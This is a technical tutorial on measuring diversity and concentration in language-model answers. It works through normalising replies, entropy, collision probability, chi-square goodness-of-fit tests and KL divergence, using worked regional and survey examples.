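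Asking for a list is a much better way to find out what a model knows than asking for one answer at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 answers per question from 18 open-weight models, using prompts that asked for one answer, two answers or every answer the model could think of. On open-ended requests from real users, a randomly chosen model gave about 14 distinct answers when asked for one at a time, 18 when asked for two and 28 when asked for all. Across the same three prompts, average quality, as scored by another model on a ten-point scale, fell from 4.9 to 4.5 to 3.7. Answers also tended to get worse towards the end of each list.

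For simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week, Liu and colleagues found that asking for all the answers produced over 90% of the valid ones. A tester can also ask for a full list to check whether a model can produce the answers missing from its single calls. If 500 single calls return only three of the fifty states but the model can list all fifty, the repetition isn't due to missing knowledge of the other 47.

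Lists are also the right thing to test when users will ask for lists. Each list counts as one observation, so 50 lists of ten states give 50 independent observations, not 500.

For an open-weight model that answers without reasoning, the tester can calculate each answer's probability directly from the token probabilities, as Ansari did for random integers. This takes far fewer calls than sampling and includes answers too rare to appear in a sample. The calculation has to cover the whole answer, because "New York", "New Jersey" and "New Mexico" may all start with the same token.

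The tester should also report the total probability of all the valid answers. If the probabilities of the fifty states add up to only 0.6, the model would give some other reply 40% of the time, and rescaling them to add up to 1 hides that.

When reasoning is on, the probabilities at the final answer are misleading. If the model has already written "I'll go with Ohio" in its reasoning, Ohio's probability at that point will be close to 1, even if the model would have chosen a different state in another run. The tester needs to make repeated single calls instead of relying on these probabilities.

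### Turn replies into items

A model can give the same answer in many forms, and a count of the raw text would treat each form as a different answer. In Atil and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 95% of the questions about humorous changes to film and band names, but its full replies weren't identical in all ten runs for any of those questions.

Parikh put replies into lower case, removed punctuation and emoji, and kept only the last word, so that "A common color is blue." became "blue". Parikh also merged plurals with singulars and combined different names for one thing, such as "T-rex" and "tyrannosaurus". Replies longer than 15 words, bare acknowledgements and single letters counted as failures.

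These rules suit categories whose items are single words but would ruin other tests. Keeping only the last word would combine North and South Carolina and count West Virginia as Virginia. Rejecting single letters would throw away every valid answer to a question with options A to D.

For a closed set, it is safer to write a table of accepted forms for each item before collecting answers. California's row might contain "California", "CA" and "Calif.". The program should look for longer names first, so it finds "West Virginia" before "Virginia". It should also save the original reply, because the tester will probably find a form that isn't in the table.

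Some replies contain more than one answer, such as "Ohio, or maybe Texas". The tester can take the first answer, count the reply as invalid, or split it between the two states, but needs to choose the rule in advance.

### Log refusals and invalid answers separately

A reply without a valid item is still information about the model, so the log should record why the item is missing. The categories are refusals, answers outside the set (such as "Puerto Rico" for a state), replies with no clear answer or cut off by the length limit, and technical errors. Only technical errors are safe to replace with a new call, and the log should still include them.

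Abaskohi and colleagues used a common alternative. If their program couldn't find an answer in a reply, a second model tried to extract it. If the model being tested hadn't produced a valid answer after five retries, they skipped that run. Retrying keeps the sample size up, but unless the tester logs every attempt, a model that often fails will look the same as one that never does.

Suppose 500 calls produce 300 answers of "California", 100 answers naming other states and 100 refusals. California makes up 75% of the valid answers but 60% of all replies, and the report should give both figures. When a task asks about many people, the answers left after refusals can be mostly about famous people, whose birthplaces may be distributed differently from those of the full set.

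A low overall failure rate can hide a problem with one model. In the census, only 360 of 78,708 calls (about 0.5%) failed to give a valid answer, but DeepSeek R1 failed 7.8% of the time.

### Exact matching or similarity scores

With a closed set, two answers are the same if they refer to the same item. Open-ended replies such as stories and slogans rarely match word for word, so researchers often compare them using *embeddings*. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, treated as a vector, and the *cosine similarity* of two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 when the directions are identical and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

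The best-known study of this kind, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), collected 50 replies per model to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with chatbots. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired replies scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

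Schaeffer and colleagues objected that most of the random pairs answered different requests, so they would naturally have little in common. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe those pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues used replies from the original study that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor that calls time a river and another that calls it a thief.

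Pairs of replies sorted under different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering program did the sorting. A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two replies express the same idea.

The objection reduces the original finding but doesn't remove it. In one of Jiang and colleagues' runs, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. It's still unclear how people would score on the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues collected replies online but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Anyone recruiting people online for a human reference distribution faces the same risk.

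Sorting the replies by content gave a clearer result than the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues had described the metaphors about time as forming two main clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what each of 2,150 replies from the original study compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90% of them and weaving in about 3%, so there was only one dominant answer.

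Labels also depend on the cleaning rules. In a newer set of 750 replies, 132 offered several metaphors to choose from. Counting every metaphor offered gave an effective number of 6.2, but counting only the replies that gave a single answer reduced it to 1.9.

Similarity scores can also reflect style instead of content. In a pilot for the census, Parikh used embeddings to compare free-form replies, and Baidu's model Ernie 4.5 was the most unusual. The difference came from its wordiness and formatting. When limited to one word, it was in the more conventional half of the models.

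For a closed set, exact matching after normalisation is the better method. If the answers are open-ended, the tester can define categories, label each reply, and have people check a sample of the labels. A tester who still wants a similarity threshold should first ask people which pairs of replies mean the same thing, then choose the threshold that best matches their judgments.

### Checklist

Before collecting:

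- Write several wordings that ask for the same thing, and check that the answer format allows every valid item.
- Write the table of accepted forms and the rule for replies with more than one answer.
- Choose single calls, lists or token probabilities according to how people will use the model.
- Run a small pilot to test the temperature setting, the length limit and the program that extracts answers.

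While collecting:

- Start a new conversation for every call, with search and code tools off.
- Mix the wordings in random order, so that a change to the model partway through doesn't affect only one of them.
- For each call, save the full prompt and reply, model identifier, host, date and time, temperature, reasoning setting and tools.

After collecting:

- Match replies to items with the prepared table, and read a random sample by hand, including some replies the program rejected.
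- Count refusals, answers outside the set, unclear or cut-off replies and technical errors separately for each model and wording.
- Report each item's share of the valid answers and of all replies.
- If a cleaning rule changed after anyone saw the results, say so and give the results under both versions.

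## Measuring how concentrated the answers are

Matching the replies to items gives the tester a count for each item in the closed set. Several measures can each summarize the concentration of those counts as a single number. Because the measures are sensitive to different parts of the distribution, two of them can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

Suppose a country has five regions, and a tester sends a model the prompt "Choose a resident of this country at random and name their region" 200 times. Each region's base rate is its share of the population.

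| Region | Base rate | Answers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.40 | 150 | 0.75 |
| South | 0.25 | 30 | 0.15 |
| East | 0.15 | 12 | 0.06 |
| West | 0.12 | 6 | 0.03 |
| Centre | 0.08 | 2 | 0.01 |

In the formulas below, qᵢ is an item's share of the answers, pᵢ is its base rate, and K is the number of items in the closed set. Σ is the sum over all items, and ln is the natural logarithm. The base-rate column uses the same formulas with pᵢ in place of qᵢ.

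| Measure | Formula | Model's answers | Base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal share | largest qᵢ | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Coverage | items that came up ÷ K | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Shannon entropy | H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ | 0.820 | 1.454 |
| Exponential of entropy | exp(H) | 2.27 | 4.28 |
| Collision probability | C = Σ qᵢ² | 0.590 | 0.266 |
| Effective number of answers | 1 ÷ C | 1.70 | 3.76 |
| Collision ratio | C(answers) ÷ C(base rates) | 2.22 | 1 |

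### How to read each measure

The *modal share*, the fraction of answers that match the most common one, is the easiest measure to explain. The model answers "North" three times in four, while two in five residents live there. *Coverage* is the fraction of the closed set that came up at least once. It is 100% here, although "Centre" came up only twice.

*Shannon entropy* is the model's average surprisal, measured against its own answers instead of other models' answers. It is 0 when every answer is the same and highest, at ln K, when all K items are equally frequent. The model's entropy is 0.820 nats, or 1.18 bits with base-2 logarithms. The exponential of the entropy in nats is easier to interpret because it gives the number of equally frequent answers that would have the same entropy.

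*Collision probability* is the chance that two independent answers match. *Measurement of Diversity* (Simpson, 1949) proposed it as a measure of how concentrated a population is across groups. Economists apply the same measure to firms' market shares and call it the Herfindahl index. It ranges from 1/K, when all K items are equally frequent, to 1, when only one item comes up. In the example, two of the model's answers match 59% of the time, while two residents chosen at random come from the same region 27% of the time.

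The effective number of answers is the inverse of the collision probability. The model's 200 answers are as concentrated as an even split among 1.70 regions, compared with 3.76 for the population.

Pairs of answers match 2.22 times as often as pairs of residents. This figure is the collision ratio, and it means that the model's effective number of answers is 45% of the population's. The ratio can't exceed the reference's effective number, which makes ratios from different tasks hard to compare. GPT-4o's random integers from 1 to 10, of which 97% were 7, have a ratio of 9.4 out of a possible 10. Its integers from 1 to 100, of which 78% were 42, have a ratio of at least 61 out of a possible 100. The second ratio is more than six times as large, although the answers are less concentrated.

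### Top answers and rare items

"North" alone contributes 95% of the model's collision probability (0.5625 of 0.5896) but only 26% of its entropy. Squaring makes small shares almost disappear, so collision probability and the measures based on it mostly reflect the top answer, and the modal share reflects only the top answer. Coverage gives an item the same weight whether it came up once or 150 times.

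Suppose the closed set were longer and the 20 answers that went to East, West and Centre went to 20 other regions instead, one each. The number of regions named would rise from 5 to 22 and the exponential of entropy from 2.27 to 2.80. But the effective number would rise only from 1.70 to 1.71, and the modal share wouldn't change.

Ecologists cover these cases with a single formula, the *Hill number* (Xu, Böttcher and Chou, 2019, *Diversity in Biology*). The Hill number of order a is (Σ qᵢ^a)^(1/(1−a)), and a higher order gives more weight to common items.

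| Order | Equivalent to | Model's answers | Base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of items that came up | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | Exponential of entropy | 2.27 | 4.28 |
| 2 | Inverse of collision probability | 1.70 | 3.76 |
| Infinity | Inverse of modal share | 1.33 | 2.50 |

The numbers never increase as the order rises, and they are all equal only when every item that came up has the same share. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) shows that when more and more rare species divide a fixed share of a population, their contribution shrinks towards zero for orders above 1 and grows without limit for orders below 1.

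All four rows are "effective numbers" as ecologists use the term, so anyone who publishes one should give its order. Below, "effective number of answers" refers to the one of order 2.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Xu and colleagues ask whether a community with four species, one of them dominant, is more diverse than one with two equally common species. If the four have shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the first community has more species (4 against 2) but a smaller effective number (1.37 against 2). Two models with those answer distributions would rank in opposite orders by coverage and by collision probability.

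A compromise is to count only the items above a minimum share. For the categories that the One-Word Census shares with the American norms, Parikh counted the answers that made up more than 5% of the total and found an average of 4.8 for people and 2.8 for models. In the regions example, all five base rates are above 5%, but only three of the model's shares are. This count leaves out stray answers and doesn't depend entirely on the most common one, though an item can cross the threshold by chance.

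Many publications give only the modal share, but a reader can often estimate the effective number from it. The top answer adds the square of its share to the collision probability. When that share is above one half, the other answers together can add at most the square of the remaining share. GPT-4's 87% for California therefore means an effective number of about 1.3, however its other answers were divided. A modal share of 58%, the median in the census, allows anything from about 2 to 3.

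### Corrections for small samples

The formula for collision probability gives slightly too high a value when the shares come from a sample, because it counts each answer as matching itself. Simpson's correction counts only pairs of different answers. If nᵢ is the count for an item and N is the total, the corrected estimate is

Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) ÷ N(N − 1).

For the regions, the numerator is 150×149 + 30×29 + 12×11 + 6×5 + 2×1 = 23,384 and the denominator is 200×199 = 39,800. The result is 0.588 instead of 0.590, and the collision ratio falls from 2.22 to 2.21.

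The correction is much larger with fewer answers or a longer list. A model that named all fifty US states equally often would have a true collision probability of 0.02 and an effective number of 50. In a sample of eight answers, the uncorrected value can't be lower than 1/8 and averages 0.14, which gives an effective number of about 7. Even with 200 answers, it averages 0.025, which gives about 40.

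The corrected estimate of the collision probability is right on average, but its inverse, the effective number, isn't. For example, if eight answers all differ, the corrected collision probability is 0 and the effective number is infinite. With small samples it's safer to report the collision probability itself, or to average it over many prompts before taking the inverse.

A reference that comes from a sample needs the same correction. If two people's answers match 10% of the time, the uncorrected value from a sample of 20 participants will average about 14.5%, which makes the model look less repetitive by comparison. Population figures from a census don't need correcting.

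*Statistics and partitioning of species diversity, and similarity among multiple communities* (Lande, 1996) compares how well samples estimate the number of species, entropy and Simpson's measure. Of the three, only Simpson's measure has an unbiased estimator, and it also had the smallest sampling error in the paper's examples.

With K possible items and N answers, entropy estimated from the sample is too low by roughly (K − 1) ÷ 2N if every item has some chance of coming up. With 200 answers, the error is only 0.01 for five regions but 0.12 for fifty states, which is enough to lower the exponential of entropy by more than a tenth. The exact correction depends on how many different items the model would ever return, and the tester doesn't know that number even with a complete list of valid items.

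Coverage is the least reliable measure in small samples. If the model's true probability for "Centre" is 1%, the region will be missing from 13% of samples of 200 answers. In those samples, coverage will fall to 80% while the other measures barely move. Uneven base rates make such gaps more likely. A model that named US states in proportion to population would leave Wyoming out of about 43% of tests with 500 answers.

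Chance error in the collision probability can be much larger than the correction. In large samples, Simpson's approximation for the collision probability's variance is 4 × [Σ qᵢ³ − (Σ qᵢ²)²] ÷ N. For the regions this gives a standard error of 0.039, so the 95% interval is about 0.51 to 0.67 for the collision probability and about 1.9 to 2.5 for the ratio. The model's answers are clearly more concentrated than the population, but a second model with a ratio of 2.0 in the same test might be no less concentrated.

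#### Several wordings

Pooling the answers to different wordings can hide concentration. If one wording always produced "North" and another always produced "South", the pooled answers would have an effective number of 2, even though each wording produced only one answer.

To summarise several wordings, the tester should average their collision probabilities rather than their effective numbers. Lande gives an example with two communities, one split 80–20 between two species and the other containing only the first species. Their effective numbers are 1.47 and 1.00, which average 1.24, but the pooled community's is only 1.22. It seems absurd that combining two groups gives less variety than they have on average. Collision probabilities avoid this problem because the pooled value for equally weighted groups can never exceed their average. In this example, the pooled value is 0.82 and the average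 is 0.84.

### Validity and diversity

The measures so far leave out refusals and answers outside the closed set. Banayeeanzade and colleagues handle these with a pair of definitions:

- *Validity* is the total probability that the model gives to valid answers.
- *Diversity* is the exponential of entropy among the valid answers, divided by the number of valid answers.

Validity and diversity both run from 0 to 1. In the regions example, validity is 1 and diversity is 2.27 ÷ 5 = 0.45. If the model had also refused 50 times, validity would fall to 200 ÷ 250 = 0.80, and diversity would still be 0.45. Reporting both prevents a model from scoring well by giving varied but unusable answers.

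This definition of diversity assumes that all valid answers are equally desirable, and so uses a uniform reference. A model that matched the regions' base rates exactly would score only 4.28 ÷ 5 = 0.86. If the reference is uneven, a tester can divide by the exponential of the reference's entropy instead of by 5, which gives the example model 2.27 ÷ 4.28 = 0.53.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues used the two measures to find out why a model repeats itself. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to name a random US state, and calculated the probability of every valid answer. They then tried several standard methods that drop unlikely tokens before each draw, at many temperatures, but none reached full validity and full diversity together. A cutoff reached 1 on both measures when the researchers supplied the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens they were.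 So the model had given the valid tokens higher probabilities than the invalid ones, and its low diversity came from how unevenly it spread probability among the valid tokens.

### The gap between the model and the reference

Researchers usually look for answers that are too concentrated, but answers can also be too spread out. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, define the *collision gap* as the model's collision probability minus the reference's. A positive gap, or a ratio above 1, means the model repeats answers more often than the reference does. A negative gap, or a ratio below 1, means less repetition than in the reference, which they call over-dispersion.

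They found both in human data. They then gave four small open models a description of a demographic group and a survey question. Three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on each of three large surveys. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had medians between 0.99 and 1.10.

They also asked the models to write programs. Programs very rarely match exactly, so they scored each pair's structural similarity from 0 to 1 and used the average score in place of the collision probability. The two Qwen models' programs were more varied than human solutions to the same problems, and the two Gemma models' programs were more alike, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. This kind of comparison doesn't require an absolute similarity threshold, because the human answers are scored the same way.

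#### What the gap consists of

Some algebra shows why the gap can have either sign. Let bᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ be the difference between an item's share of the answers and its base rate. Squaring pᵢ + bᵢ and adding up over the items gives

C(answers) − C(base rates) = Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ.

The first term, the *squared bias*, is never negative, so any departure from the base rates adds to it. The second, the *alignment* term, is positive when the model overuses common items and negative when it overuses rare ones.

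| Region | Difference bᵢ | bᵢ² | 2pᵢbᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | +0.35 | 0.1225 | +0.2800 |
| South | −0.10 | 0.0100 | −0.0500 |
| East | −0.09 | 0.0081 | −0.0270 |
| West | −0.09 | 0.0081 | −0.0216 |
| Centre | −0.07 | 0.0049 | −0.0112 |
| Total | 0 | 0.1536 | +0.1702 |

The two totals add up to the gap of 0.324. A little over half of the gap comes from alignment, because the model's extra answers went to the largest region. If the model had named all five regions equally often, the squared bias would be 0.066 and the alignment term −0.132. The gap would then be −0.066 and the ratio 0.75.

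With a uniform reference, every pᵢ is the same, so the differences cancel out and the alignment term is always zero. The gap then can't be negative, which means tests with random numbers can't detect over-dispersion, even if it is common in other tasks.

Skobelev and colleagues' full formula has a third term because it describes the average result of training a model many times on different samples of data. In that version, bᵢ is the difference between the average trained model and the reference. The third term is the *variance* of the trained models around their average, and it can only increase the expected gap. A tester with one finished model can't measure this variance. Skobelev and colleagues measured it by training 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes.

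Sampling the answers has a similar effect, because chance variation in the observed shares raises the uncorrected collision probability. In the regions example, the increase is about 0.002, which Simpson's correction removes.

#### A limit on the gap

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap, whatever its sign, can't be larger than the square root of the KL divergence from the reference to the model:

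|C(answers) − C(base rates)| ≤ √(Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)).

The proof compares pairs of answers from the model with pairs from the reference. The difference between their matching rates can't exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between the pair distributions. Two independent draws have twice the KL divergence of one, so the matching rates differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence for a single answer.

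For the regions, the KL divergence is 0.346 and the limit is 0.589, well above the actual gap of 0.324. The limit is often loose. The researchers also derived a tighter limit for exact matches and checked it on 150,000 predictions by small models trained on an artificial language. It always held, but the median difference was only 14% of that limit.

The result is more useful as a guarantee than as an estimate. A model whose distribution is very close to the reference must also have nearly the right concentration. Conversely, a gap of 0.324 means the KL divergence is at least 0.324², or 0.105. The limit gives no information when the KL divergence is 1 or more, since the gap can't exceed 1. This includes the case where the tester calculates the divergence from raw counts and an item with a positive base rate never came up, which makes the divergence infinite.

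### Equal concentration with the wrong items

A small gap doesn't show that the distributions are close. Suppose a second model swaps the two largest shares, giving North 25% of its answers and South 40%, and gets the other three regions exactly right. The collision probability is still 0.266 and the collision ratio is exactly 1. The modal share, coverage, entropy and effective number also match the population's, because none of the formulas depends on which region has which share.

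Although the ratio is 1, the model names South 60% more often than its population share implies, and North almost 40% less often. In the decomposition, a squared bias of 0.045 and an alignment term of −0.045 cancel out. A model that reversed the order of the regions, giving Centre 40% of the answers and North 8%, would also have a ratio of 1, even though 45% of its answers would have to move to other regions to match the population.

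In the survey results, for example, Qwen3.5-2B's median collision ratios were close to 1 before any fine-tuning. But at that stage the median total variation distance between a model's answers and people's was at least 0.318 for every model and survey. For a typical question and demographic group, Qwen3.5-2B therefore put about a third or more of its probability on the wrong options. Noise in the human data explains only a small part of this, because the median distances fell to between 0.057 and 0.109 after fine-tuning.

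A median ratio near 1 can also hide opposite errors, with too much repetition on some questions and too little on others. Skobelev and colleagues warn that these medians don't show a match for individual questions and groups. A tester who reports a collision ratio should therefore list each item's share beside its base rate, and compare the two distributions item by item using a distance measure and a significance test.

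## Testing repeated answers to one prompt

A *goodness-of-fit test* calculates how often a model that drew its answers from the reference distribution would, by chance, produce counts at least as far from that distribution as the observed ones. The regions example is the simplest case for this test because each of the model's 200 answers came from a new conversation and the five base rates are exact.

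### Pearson's chi-square, step by step

1. **State the hypothesis.** The *null hypothesis* is that each answer is an independent draw from the base rates, with a 40% chance of North, 25% of South, and so on.
2. **Calculate the expected counts.** Multiplying each base rate by 200 gives 80, 50, 30, 24 and 16.
3. **Add up the differences.** For each region, subtract the expected count from the observed count, square the result and divide by the expected count. The total is the chi-square statistic, χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² ÷ Eᵢ, where Oᵢ is the observed count and Eᵢ the expected count.
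4. **Find the degrees of freedom.** This is the number of items minus one, because four of the counts and the total determine the fifth count. Here it is 4.
5. **Look up the probability.** With 4 degrees of freedom, a perfect sampler exceeds 9.49 in 5% of tests and 13.28 in 1%.

| Region | Observed | Expected | Contribution to χ² | Standardised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 150 | 80 | 61.25 | +10.1 |
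| South | 30 | 50 | 8.00 | −3.3 |
| East | 12 | 30 | 10.80 | −3.6 |
| West | 6 | 24 | 13.50 | −3.9 |
| Centre | 2 | 16 | 12.25 | −3.6 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 105.80 | |

The chi-square statistic is 105.8, and only large values are evidence against the model. A perfect sampler would reach 105.8 or more in about six of every 10²² tests. This probability is the *p-value*, and testers usually reject the null hypothesis when it is below 0.05 or 0.01.

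*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same test when the model chooses from a fixed list, and other tests when the target is a continuous range of numbers. Zhao and colleagues also divide the tests this way.

#### Checking independence

The p-value is valid only if the answers are independent. If a faulty program saved every reply twice, the shares would stay the same but chi-square would double to 211.6.

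*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* checks independence by measuring how strongly each digit correlates with the digits from earlier calls. Region names have no numerical order, so a tester can instead count how often consecutive answers match. In the regions example, about 117 of the 199 consecutive pairs (59%) should match if the calls are independent. A much higher number would suggest that something carried over between calls.

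Comparing the first half of the answers with the second also helps. When Zhao and colleagues collected up to 2,000 answers in separate calls, the distance between the answers and the target rose gradually. If all the answers come from one fixed distribution, that distance should on average fall towards the model's true distance. A steady rise in a single run could be chance, or the model or its host could have changed partway through.

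Answers to different wordings don't come from one distribution either, so the tester should run the test separately for each wording.

### Finding the items that differ

A large chi-square shows that the answers don't fit the base rates somewhere, and the *standardised residuals* show where. A residual is the difference between the observed and expected counts, divided by the standard deviation that a perfect sampler's count would have:

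(Oᵢ − Eᵢ) ÷ √(Eᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

For a perfect sampler, about 95% of residuals fall between −2 and +2. North's residual of +10.1 is far outside that range.

The negative residuals are harder to interpret, because extra answers for one region must come from the others. To check whether the other four regions also differ from their relative base rates, the tester can leave out North and rescale the remaining base rates to add up to 1. The expected split of the 50 remaining answers is then about 20.8, 12.5, 10 and 6.7, but the observed split is 30, 12, 6 and 2. Chi-square is 8.9 with 3 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.03). Most of the mismatch therefore comes from North, but there is weaker evidence that the model also gives South too often relative to the smaller regions.

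#### Correcting for many tests

Each residual is a separate test. If a tester checks all fifty US states at the 5% level, a perfect sampler will produce two or three false alarms on average. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. For five regions the level becomes 0.01, and a residual must be beyond ±2.58 to count as significant. For fifty states the level becomes 0.001, and the limit is ±3.29. All five residuals in the table are beyond ±2.58.

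The same correction applies when a tester runs one test on each of many prompts or models. If someone tests 100 prompts and reports the four with p-values below 0.05, that is about as many as chance alone would produce.

A tester who suspects a particular item can avoid most of the correction by testing only that item against all the others combined. Suppose a model names Ohio 5% of the time, instead of the 2% expected from an even spread, and names the other states equally often. The test on all fifty states needs roughly 650 calls to have an 80% chance of detecting this. A one-sided exact test for overuse of Ohio alone needs about 250, but the tester must choose Ohio before seeing the answers.

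### Small expected counts and zeros

The chi-square distribution only approximates the chances of different results, and the approximation can be poor when expected counts are small. Penn State's *Chi-Square Goodness-of-Fit Tests* gives the usual rule of thumb, an expected count of at least 5. A textbook from MacEwan University allows up to 20% of expected counts to be below 5, as long as all are at least 1.

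The regions pass easily, with a smallest expected count of 16, but the US states often don't. With 200 calls and an even reference, every state has an expected count of 4. If the reference is population, Wyoming's expected count is 0.34, and raising it to 5 would take about 3,000 calls. Three answers of "Wyoming" would add about 21 to chi-square, more than any region except North adds.

One solution is to combine rare items into a single "other" category before collecting the answers. This makes the expected counts large enough, but the test can no longer detect differences among the combined items.

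Pearson's statistic is also less reliable for long lists. According to *Multinomial Goodness-of-Fit Based on U-Statistics* (2018), it can be badly biased when there are about as many items as answers, or more, and items with tiny reference shares make it unstable. In *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials* (2017), Balakrishnan and Wasserman simulated 400 draws from 1,000 items, a few common and most rare. Pearson's test often missed the change when they increased the shares of the two most common items, much as a model that repeats itself might.

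A modified statistic worked much better:

Σ [(Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² − Oᵢ] ÷ max(pᵢ, 1/K),

where K is the number of items. It never divides by a share smaller than 1/K, so a few answers naming very rare items can't dominate the total. For the fifty states, Wyoming's divisor would be 2% instead of 0.17%. Language models often repeat themselves so heavily that any of these tests would detect it, so the modification matters most for moderate mismatches over long lists.

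#### A simulated exact test

As LibreTexts' *Chi Square Test of Goodness of Fit* explains, an exact test calculates the probability of the results directly instead of relying on the chi-square approximation. But 200 answers can divide among five regions in about 70 million ways, and among fifty states in far too many to list. Simulation avoids having to list them:

1. Calculate the chosen statistic for the real answers.
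2. Have a computer draw 200 answers from the base rates and calculate the same statistic.
3. Repeat the second step 9,999 times.
4. Count the simulated values at least as large as the real one, add 1 and divide by 10,000.

The resulting p-value doesn't depend on the size of the expected counts. Its smallest possible value is 0.0001, which is small enough for most purposes, and the tester can run more simulations if a correction for many tests requires a smaller one. The method works with Pearson's statistic, the modified version or a distance between distributions. Balakrishnan and Wasserman also find their cutoffs by simulating from the reference.

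#### Items with a base rate of zero

If an item has a share of zero in the reference, its expected count is zero and the chi-square formula divides by zero. Simulation can't fix this, because a perfect sampler would never give that answer. The tester has to find out why the share is zero. If the item isn't a valid answer, it belongs with the answers outside the set. If the table leaves out rare items, as the American category norms do, the tester needs a fuller table or an "other" category with a realistic share.

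### Measuring the size of a mismatch

If the model had given 2,000 answers with the same shares, chi-square would be 1,058 instead of 105.8, although the mismatch would be no larger. The p-value also depends on the number of answers, so testers need a separate measure of the size of the mismatch. The two most common are total variation distance and KL divergence.

For the regions, the total variation distance is (0.35 + 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.07) ÷ 2 = 0.35, so 35% of the answers would have to move to other regions to match the population. This distance is also the largest difference between any group of regions' share of the answers and its share of the population. Here that group is North alone, with 75% of the answers and 40% of the population. The margin of error for North's share of the answers is about 6 points, so the true distance is probably between 0.29 and 0.41.

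KL divergence has two directions, which usually give different values:

- KL(answers, base rates) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ) = 0.28 nats
- KL(base rates, answers) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ) = 0.35 nats

Multiplying the first by twice the number of answers gives 111, the statistic for the *likelihood-ratio test*. This test is an alternative to Pearson's with the same degrees of freedom, and it leads to the same conclusion here.

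#### Why KL divergence can be infinite

Suppose the two "Centre" answers had been "North" instead, leaving no answers of Centre. KL(answers, base rates) would rise only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31, because an item with no answers adds nothing to the sum. But KL(base rates, answers) would be infinite, because the formula would divide Centre's base rate by zero. KL(answers, base rates) becomes infinite only when the model gives an answer whose base rate is zero.

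Researchers often avoid infinite values by *smoothing*, which adds a small number to every count. In the example without Centre, KL(base rates, answers) then depends heavily on that number:

| Added to each count | KL(base rates, answers) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 0 | infinite |

The data are the same in every row, so a KL divergence is hard to interpret unless the report gives its direction and any smoothing. Total variation distance is symmetric and needs no smoothing, which makes it the better main measure when a model never returns some items.

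#### A large statistic with a similar distance

*Random Silicon Sampling* (2024), by Sun, Lee and colleagues, shows that the size of a chi-square statistic can mislead. They gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of randomly generated Americans and compared its answers with those in a real election survey. One question asked whether the federal government should do more about opioid addiction, should do less, or was doing the right amount.

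| | White respondents | Black respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Real people who said "more" | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| Simulated people who said "more" | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| Chi-square | 979 | 128 |
| KL(survey, answers) | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Total variation distance | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The total variation distances can be calculated from the published percentages. Chi-square is nearly eight times as large for White respondents as for Black respondents, mainly because the White sample was larger, but the KL divergence is smaller for White respondents. The published figures imply about 3,700 White and 470 Black respondents, with about as many simulated people as respondents in each group.

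The higher KL divergence for Black respondents isn't good evidence of a worse match, either. None of the simulated Black respondents said "less", compared with 6% of the real ones, so the divergence should be infinite. The calculation must have replaced the zero with a small share, and the result depends on its size. A share of about 0.2% reproduces the published 0.52, while 0.02% would give about 0.66. By total variation distance, the model did about equally badly for both groups.

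The two measures also give different results on a question about gun regulation. KL divergence is almost the same for White and Black respondents (0.087 and 0.085), but total variation distance is 0.20 for White respondents and 0.13 for Black ones. KL divergence puts more weight on an option that simulated Black respondents rarely chose. Only 1.3% of them wanted guns to be easier to buy, compared with 6.7% of real Black respondents.

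#### How much a difference matters

Zhao and colleagues used a stricter significance level of 0.01 because, with 1,000 answers per test, minor deviations are more likely to be significant. This only reduces the problem, because with enough answers even a trivial difference will be significant at any fixed level.

The practical effect of a mismatch is a better measure of its size than a p-value. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports p-values below 10⁻²³⁰ for random digits, which show that the models fail but don't measure the harm that could result. In a security example, the researchers told Google's Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who knew how often a model inspects each server would attack the one it inspects least. The attack would succeed 75% of the time if the inspections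 were even, but 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### The noise floor

Even a perfect sampler's answers won't match the reference exactly. The average distance between the two at a given sample size is the *noise floor*, which can be surprisingly high for a long list.

An exact formula for it appears in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution* (2012), by Berend and Kontorovich. If an item has a base rate p, its count in N answers differs from the expected count by an average of

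2(m + 1) × C(N, m + 1) × p^(m+1) × (1 − p)^(N−m),

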